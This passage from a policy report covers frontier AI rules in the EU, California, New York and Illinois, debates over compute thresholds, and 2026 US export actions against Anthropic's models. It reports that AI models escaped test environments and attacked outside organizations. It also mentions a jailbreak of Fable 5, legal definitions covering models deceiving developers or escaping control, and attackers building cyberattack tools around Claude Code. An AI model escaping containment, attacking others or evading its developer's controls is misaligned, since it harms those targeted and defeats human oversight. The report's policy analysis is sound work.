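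The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to August 29. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other set, which had little to do with the 10^25 threshold, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined the informal dialogues.

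A harder case followed in October, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments over the summer and attacked other organizations. OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organizations. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office asked both companies for details and that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied.

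Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the AI Office would not apply the rules during testing, but would once a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). If the lawyers are right, the EU loses part of the benefit of a compute threshold, which is that it identifies a model before release.

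The Commission has so far only requested information, and it is assessing the answers. It may open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. A study by the think tank Pour Demain, described in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the EU AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

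### California's SB 53

California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and the training process rewards its successes. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that Biden's revoked order used the same figure.

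A second test separates the richest companies. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), such a company must:

- publish a safety framework on its website, review it every year, and explain any major change within 30 days
- summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk whenever it releases a new model
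- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

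SB 53 largely lets each company decide what goes in its framework, including the capability levels at which it considers a model dangerous and the precautions it will take. Once the company publishes the framework, it must follow it. Each violation of the law, including a failure to follow the framework, can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. This gives companies some reason to promise less, although the public can read even a vague framework.

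Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties. They must publish basic facts about each new model, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. But the penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and no revenue could train a model with 10^26 operations, fail to report a critical safety incident, and face no fine under that clause.

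Every frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control of a model and theft of its weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

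On a plain reading, an attack like the one on Hugging Face might not qualify. Nobody has reported injuries, and a break-in at one company falls far short of $1 billion in damage. California would then have to rely on the deception clause or voluntary reports, while the EU could at least ask questions.

In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) support California's law as a first step and describe its purpose as producing evidence for later policy. They think California will have to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. They also treat some basic questions as unsettled, including which companies the rules should cover and how detailed a framework should be.

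There is little public evidence yet of how well SB 53 works. The state keeps incident reports and internal risk assessments out of public records, and its first anonymized summary of incidents is due from January 2027. Outsiders can read the companies' frameworks but can't compare them with what the companies told the state.

### New York's RAISE Act

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) that legislators passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost above $100 million (Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025)). It also covered some models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies often use this technique to make cheaper versions of their own flagship models (MultiState's *New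 York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*).

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes to it, and she signed those changes in March 2026. The final version takes effect on January 1, 2027. It copies California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and drops the provision on distilled models. The changes cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

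New York's requirements for frameworks and model reports closely follow California's wording. But New York gives a developer only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, counted from when it has enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also requires a large frontier developer to file a statement with that office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, and a company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day. Large developers also share the office's running costs.

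New York's office can write further reporting rules. This power may matter more than the small differences between the two states' laws, because California's law gives its agencies much less room to require more reporting. In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein called New York's law another unique state standard, in tension with the Trump administration's preference for a single federal law.

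### Illinois follows, and Utah does not

Illinois became the third state to enact such a law on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act uses the same two tests and adds yearly independent audits, which a later section covers. Filings with the state begin in January 2027, and the duty to publish a framework begins a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The other details in the table below come from a late version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

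| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue test for the heaviest duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Who receives incident reports | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline for incidents | No undue delay (2 to 15 days under the code) | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
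| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Frameworks or risk duties begin | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |

Utah nearly joined them. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, proposed a bill that set a threshold of 10^26 operations and placed its heaviest duties on companies earning at least $500 million. The White House called the bill "unfixable" in February 2026, and it failed in the state senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

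Levi and colleagues describe the state laws as a patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three states have in effect set a national standard, since developers of advanced models operate everywhere. Davis Wright Tremaine's description is more accurate on coverage, because a developer can calculate its compute and revenue once and know whether it is covered in all three states. The laws differ in deadlines and paperwork, but a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will meet all three deadlines in ordinary cases.

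Penalties differ far more between the EU and US states than among the states themselves. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million in the EU. In California it is $1 million per violation, which is 0.01% of that revenue. A company that size is more likely to obey California's law to protect its reputation than to avoid the fine.

### The case for counting FLOP

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main case for these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that training compute is the best available way to decide which general-purpose models deserve a closer look, because it tends to rise with a model's capabilities and therefore with the potential harm from misuse or accidents. Developers can easily calculate it before training starts, and outsiders with access to the right records can check it. A high threshold also spares small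 companies, because large amounts of compute are expensive.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours on the assumptions used earlier for the H100 (16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization). At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $140 million. A run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $14 million, which few university laboratories can afford.

Heim and Koessler proposed compute as a first filter, not as the sole basis for a developer's obligations. Regulators would then look at test results and other evidence of danger. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to do some paperwork. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is worse, because the law may never lead anyone to examine it.

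### What the count leaves out

Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's nonprofit laboratory, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that thresholds like those in force would probably fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One of her examples was Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, which easily outperformed Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with more than 20 times as many parameters. By the formula above, and using the developers' reported amounts of training data, Llama 3 8B also took only about a fifth of the compute to train.

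A later example crosses a legal threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, five months after Llama 3.1 405B. It activates 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its main training run took about:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

In DeepSeek's own tests, its model beat the Llama model on most benchmarks. DeepSeek had trained it with less than a tenth of the compute used for Llama, and with less than the 10^25 floating-point operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

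Distillation widens the gap further. If one company uses 10^26 FLOP to train a strong model and another uses 10^24 to train a small model on the strong model's answers, the second company's total is 1% of the first's. The EU would add the compute that produced the answers to the small model's total, but not the compute that trained the strong model. New York's original bill was the only attempt among these laws to deal with distillation directly.

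Training compute also excludes the computing used to run a model. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Users with different budgets can therefore get quite different capabilities from the same model, with the same training total.

Some gains come from what people build around a model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such system to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate system for cyberattacks around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Specialized data can also improve performance. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which it helped as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. With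 a gain that large in a dangerous field, a model trained with 10^23 operations would perform in that field like one trained with 10^26, but the gain would not count toward the compute threshold of any law in the table.

Some of these examples are weaker evidence against the threshold than others. Big Sleep and the Chinese group both used strong models from companies that easily meet the revenue test, so disclosure laws would generally cover the developers. Goemans and colleagues also note that the more complex systems may gain most from highly capable models. Small models that match large ones with a fraction of the compute are a bigger problem, because their developers may have no disclosure duties.

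### A fixed number over time

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. Sastry and colleagues found that the compute used to train notable AI systems was doubling about every six months, so more models cross the threshold over time. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months, so a capability that once required more compute than the threshold can eventually be reached with less.

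Suppose that the most advanced model takes exactly 10^26 FLOP on the day a law takes effect, and that both trends continue:

| Months later | Largest training run | Run needed to match the original model | H100s for a 90-day matching run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 24 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 4,000 |
| 48 | 2.6 × 10^28 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 500 |

After two years, the American threshold no longer covers a new model as capable as the original, while the European one still narrowly covers it. After four years, neither covers it. The eight-month figure is uncertain, with a range of five to 14 months. At 14 months, matching the original model after two years would take about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. At five months, it would take 3.6 × 10^24, which is below both thresholds.

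In September 2024, BIS said that virtually no model then in use exceeded 10^26 FLOP. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that between 45 and 148 models would exceed that threshold by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 would exceed 10^25 FLOP.

Whether this is a failure depends on what the law is for. California's legislature wanted to follow the most advanced models while sparing smaller companies behind them, and for that purpose a fixed threshold slowly becomes too low. But a model that can give expert help with a biological weapon is no less dangerous because other models have improved. For preventing harms like that, the threshold becomes too high. The legislature partly acknowledged this when it wrote that models from smaller companies might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

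*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) makes a good argument for thresholds. Better algorithms also help the companies with the most compute, so those companies will usually reach a dangerous capability first. Disclosure by those companies then gives everyone else some warning. In the table, the warning comes about two years before 4,000 chips are enough to reach the same capability. The argument works for a law meant to inform governments, but fairly badly for one meant to prevent anyone from having the capability.

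### Movable thresholds and other tests

The simplest remedy is to let someone change the threshold. In the EU, the Commission can amend it without a new law, though the European Parliament and the member states can object. The Commission can also designate smaller models, so the EU has the most flexible of the four systems on paper.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would similarly have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, late amendments replaced that power with yearly advice from the state's Department of Technology, starting by January 1, 2027. The legislature must then pass any change. Annual advice is slow compared with a halving time of eight months, but the earlier version would have let one elected official decide which companies the law covered.

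The threshold could also be relative. Hooker suggested setting it by a model's position among its contemporaries, and combining compute with other signs of risk. Kumar and Manning found that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But a developer would need to know how much compute its rivals had used, which they often keep secret. It might also fall under the law, or out of it, because of another developer's training run. California told its Department of Technology to prefer definitions that let developers know early whether they are covered, which counts against a relative threshold.

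New York's abandoned spending test would have adjusted for cheaper hardware but not for better algorithms. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs $140 million, which is above the test's $100 million threshold. If the price of computing fell by half, the same run would cost $70 million and no longer be covered. The test would therefore have kept tracking the biggest spenders as hardware got cheaper. But better algorithms also make a given capability cheaper to reach, so models with that capability would have fallen further below the threshold.

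Revenue is easier to verify than compute or spending because companies already report it to investors or tax authorities. California's late amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which protects medium-sized firms. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, since a well-funded start-up with no product could still train a dangerous model. The states reduce this problem by using revenue only to assign the heavier duties and the fines, and defining frontier developers by compute alone.

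Testing capabilities directly comes closest to measuring what legislators care about. The laws already rely on it at the second stage, where the EU's duties and the states' frameworks require large developers to assess what their models can do. It would work badly as the first stage because someone would have to test every model to find out which ones needed testing, and the results would arrive only after training. Goemans and colleagues add that developers can't anticipate everything users will get a model to do, and suggest asking what someone with given resources could do with it in a given time.

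Keeping compute as the filter doesn't settle who checks developers' calculations. Ansari found that European and American regulators depend on developers' own figures. California's Department of Technology must consider whether outsiders could verify any new definition it recommends, but the law doesn't give the department a way to inspect a training run.

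## June 2026: an export order that shut off two AI models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign national could use its two newest Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Public access to Fable 5 resumed on July 1.

The June order was the first known use of US export law to restrict a particular advanced model, according to a guide for companies on Mondaq (2026). Commerce's earlier AI rules covered chips and, in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it never enforced, model weights. The amount of compute behind Fable 5 played no part in the June order, but Commerce imposed the order through an is-informed letter, the same kind of private notice it had used to stop chip shipments to China.

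### A voluntary framework

Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. The White House had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that officials had argued for weeks about how restrictive and mandatory testing of new models should be.

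The final text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave security agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

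- ask whether its model counted
- give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- work with officials to choose those partners.

A developer can calculate whether a training run will exceed 10^26 FLOP, but it can't know what a classified threshold is unless officials tell it.

Trump's order also ruled out reading its section on new models as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. That limit applied only to the section itself. Another clause left every agency's existing legal powers intact, including Commerce's power over exports.

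### The shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and has strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organizations could use it, for defensive security work. The government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved it, while a similar source told Axios only that officials had not objected.

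Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a "jailbreak", a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic has confirmed that Amazon's researchers wrote a report about it. Most of what is known about the next 24 hours comes from unnamed sources in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). They said Amazon called officials on the evening of June 11, that at least five other companies also raised concerns, and that officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat.

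David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said publicly that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Fortune (2026)).

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access. Lutnick required a license for access by any foreign national anywhere, including people in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic's foreign staff also lost access.

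Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Many businesses reach its models through internal tools and automated programs, so a request from an American company may come from a foreign employee. The identity checks that Commerce proposed for cloud companies in 2024 would not have solved this problem, because they would have identified the customer but not its employees.

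### The dispute over the danger

Lutnick wrote that officials feared the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in the Miami Herald based on a copy of the letter. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials also suspected a Chinese group had already gained access to Mythos, which may have been another motive. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, pointed out that this account has a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised the matter with the company.

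In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor software flaws that were already known. It later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws. Amazon had also got Fable 5 to show how an attacker could exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same.

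Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but some outsiders agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

Hoefer separates two tests a government could apply. Under the first, it would restrict a model only if the model lets an adversary do something new. Under the second, it would restrict any model with a sensitive ability, even if rivals offer the same ability. Anthropic's evidence is strong under the first test but nearly irrelevant under the second. Hoefer thinks the second is worth considering because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread.

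Anthropic itself had predicted that someone would eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities. A worried official could also have cited that risk, but it was just as great on June 9, when the government let the release go ahead.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global (2026)). He said that assessing models was the job of another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If so, the government's case rested more on what Mythos could do without safeguards than on how easily someone could remove Fable's.

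Some observers suspected that the order came from a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labeled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection. The government treated OpenAI similarly two weeks later, which gives his denial some support, although OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

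### Two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq (2026). Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for particular exports because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in certain countries. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind the EAR, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before.

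Neither ground fits the order well. Section 744.22 concerns named countries such as China and Russia, but Lutnick's order also covered Canadians and Britons. The government could argue that a Chinese agency might open an account through a front company in a friendly country, but the agency might also use an American front, and the order did not restrict American users.

Section 4817 sets out a process for identifying emerging technologies that involves other agencies and public notice. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. Kessler later said that is-informed letters, unlike licenses, do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments. That may be right for section 744.22, but it doesn't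 explain how Commerce met the separate requirements of section 4817.

### Is using a model an export?

Both grounds assume that something crosses a border, or passes to a foreigner, when a person uses a model on Anthropic's servers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers whether that something is the model's weights, its answers or access itself. He calls the government's legal framework plausible on its face.

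Weights are the easiest case, because they are the technology itself and anyone with enough chips can run a copy. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. A control on weights would therefore apply to foreign employees who work with them directly, but not to ordinary users.

Some of the models' answers might also qualify as "technology", which the EAR define to include information needed to develop or use controlled items. Those items could include tools for cyberattacks. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not say which controlled items their answers would help anyone build.

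The remaining possibility is that access to the model counts as an export. Giving a foreigner in the United States access is a deemed export only if it releases technology or source code, and users of Fable 5 send questions and get answers without seeing the weights, design or code. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat that exchange as a release, since BIS said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not one. BIS's earlier advisory opinions on cloud computing also count against that reading.

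Commerce's best answer is probably that access allows distillation, which might in time give a foreign laboratory much of what the weights contain. But the rules on ordinary software weaken this argument. The EAR exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Congress also seemed to think that BIS lacked this power. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to items under the EAR. The vote isn't conclusive evidence that BIS lacked the power, since legislators sometimes spell out a power an agency already has.

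The new theory was also hard to reconcile with BIS's treatment of chips. In June 2026, a firm in Shanghai could still train an ordinary commercial model on rented H100s in Virginia without anyone needing a license, but Anthropic needed a license to let a Canadian engineer in San Francisco use Fable 5.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so a court may never decide the question.

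### How the controls ended

On June 26, Lutnick lifted the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The model with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because officials knew exactly who would be using it.

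Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, reported from his letter that Anthropic had agreed to:

- look for and deal with security risks in the two models
- work with the government on protocols for them and for future models
- tell the government about malicious activity.

Lutnick said Commerce might impose the license requirement again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments.

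Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks the reported bypass more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing capacity for testing. It also called for laws that apply equally to all developers of such models.

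### OpenAI shows its model first

Developers were already letting the government test models before release. Anthropic says its cooperation goes back nearly two years, and CAISI had agreements with the major laboratories. In June 2026, the government began to influence when a model was released to the public and who could use it before then.

OpenAI had shown officials its plans for GPT-5.6 and what the model could do. Two White House offices then asked the company to start with a small group of government-approved partners, an unnamed source told Axios. OpenAI confirmed that it was limiting access at the government's request and said it had told officials which partners were taking part. It began the limited release on June 26 but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

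CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) described a "green light" from the administration. A White House official disputed this, saying that companies decide on releases themselves and that "no such permission is required or granted".

That accurately describes the June 2 order. But while OpenAI was deciding, its main rival's best public model was offline by government order. Kessler himself linked the two in July, when he told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path.

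### Control by private letter

Lutnick's order applied only to foreigners, but Americans lost access to the models too. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that this was the aim, and that officials used export law knowing that Anthropic could comply only by shutting the models down. The reported 90-minute demand supports this view, because it was for complete withdrawal and came hours before anyone mentioned exports in writing.

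Export law suited that purpose because it let Commerce act within a day. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has regularly sent is-informed letters about chip sales to China, but never one this broad. BIS published its 2022 and 2023 chip rules, took comments and answered critics, but other companies learned the terms of the June order from leaks and from Anthropic, and had to guess whether their models might be next. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone.

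Days before the order, Amodei had himself argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, provided there were protections against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Later in 2026, members of Congress proposed laws to create such a power. Mayer Brown suggested a quicker remedy under existing law. Once BIS knows which capabilities concern it, it could list them publicly in a category that the EAR reserve for newly controlled items, so every developer could see the limit.

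## November 2026: licenses for renting compute to Chinese companies

On November 19, 2026, the United States began requiring licenses for foreign data centers that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. The requirement starts at the equivalent of about 758 H100s and applies in every foreign country. It comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also added a license requirement for chip shipments to five countries and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. The bureau issued the 2026 document as an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. Comments are due by January 19, 2027.

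According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. (An executive order made "super intelligence" the government's term for artificial intelligence.) The law firm WilmerHale's summary, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), took this as a sign that officials had disagreed about whether to issue the rule. BIS announced the rule three days after Jensen Huang resigned from NVIDIA. But lawyers had long expected a rule on rental, so the scandal probably affected the timing more than the contents.

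### How a rule about chips covers rental

BIS did not declare that renting out a computer is an export. Its new section 744.24 of the EAR controls the chips according to who will use them. Anyone who sends advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data center needs a license if they know two things:

- The data center provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", which is the TPP of all the chips added together.
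- That access is for companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or for companies whose ultimate parent is based there.

The requirement also covers chips that are already installed. If an operator buys chips for European customers and later rents them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the new use as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs a license, even though the chips haven't moved. WilmerHale notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips.

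Suppliers must warn buyers about the restriction on later uses, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. A foreign manufacturer can't escape the restriction by putting the chips into its own servers. The EAR often exempt foreign products with a small share of American parts, but this exemption doesn't apply here, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

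BIS will judge applications case by case, which on paper is more lenient than its policy on sales. It still presumes denial when an exporter applies to sell B200s to a company in China, but not when a Malaysian data center applies to rent B200s to the same company.

### What 12 million TPP amounts to

The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

At 16 bits and 40% utilization, 758 H100s running for a year (31.5 million seconds) would perform:

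758 × 989.5 trillion × 0.4 × 31.5 million ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

That is just under the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The same chips could repeat DeepSeek-V3's main training run in about four months but would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. A customer using newer B200 chips would cross the threshold with 334 of them, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

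WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single company receive more than twice as much computing power every year without a license. The rental deals that became public before November were all far above the threshold. ByteDance's 36,000 B200s in Malaysia have about 108 times its TPP, and Tencent's 15,000 in Japan have 45 times.

A low threshold is harder for developers to stay under, but violations of it are also harder to detect. Servers holding 758 H100s draw about one megawatt, a tenth of the smallest load that satellites can reliably detect, so BIS will have to depend on what data centers know about their customers.

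BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among them. Data centers are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data to one another as a single system, even if the links are purely digital. Having the same owner isn't enough to make two sites linked, according to *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), a guide to the rule by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad.

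AnJie Broad also finds it unclear whether BIS counts each Chinese customer separately or all of them together. If ten Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s from the same data center, they exceed the 758 threshold only if BIS counts them together.

A customer could also rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers. Read literally, the rule would not require any of them to get a license, because it measures what a data center supplies, not the customer's total. The customer would struggle to train one large model across such scattered chips, but could more easily use them for inference or generating training data.

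### Indirect access and the exception for recommendations

BIS anticipated that a Chinese company might ask a firm in another country to rent the chips and train a model for it. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the restriction covers access by a customer from an unrestricted country that trains or helps train models for a Chinese company, or provides models to one.

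The last of these is very broad. A French developer that runs its chatbot on rented chips in Sweden and sells subscriptions to a company in Shanghai is, in ordinary language, providing a model to a Chinese company. BIS may not intend to cover such sales, but the explanation quoted by Holland & Knight doesn't clearly exclude them.

BIS made one exception, for "commercial recommender systems", which it says don't pose the same threat to national security. These systems rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, as when a social media app picks the next video. The exception could matter a great deal to ByteDance and Alibaba, whose main businesses depend on recommendations.

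The exception applies only if the arrangement is reported to BIS and the system is "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for recommendations. A system that generates new content doesn't qualify. A company would lose the exception if it used its rented chips to rank videos during the day and to train a language model at night.

### Why silence counts as knowledge

A seller needs a license under section 744.24 only if it knows how the data center will use the chips. An ordinary knowledge test would give sellers a reason not to ask, so BIS expects them to find out what know-your-customer (KYC) checks a data center runs and to be able to show officials the results.

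If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a forbidden use, and the seller must resolve the doubt before it ships anything. An operator with something to hide therefore gains nothing by refusing to answer, but an honest operator with poor records may lose the sale.

The checks must cover direct or indirect ownership and control by anyone based in China or another restricted country, not just the location of the customer's headquarters. According to the National Law Review, BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the rule by reorganizing or spinning off subsidiaries.

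The new duty reaches foreign data centers through their suppliers, whereas the Commerce Department's 2024 cloud proposal left out American providers' foreign subsidiaries. An operator in Johor would find it hard to buy more NVIDIA chips without opening its customer list to a supplier that deals with American officials, even if it never deals with them itself.

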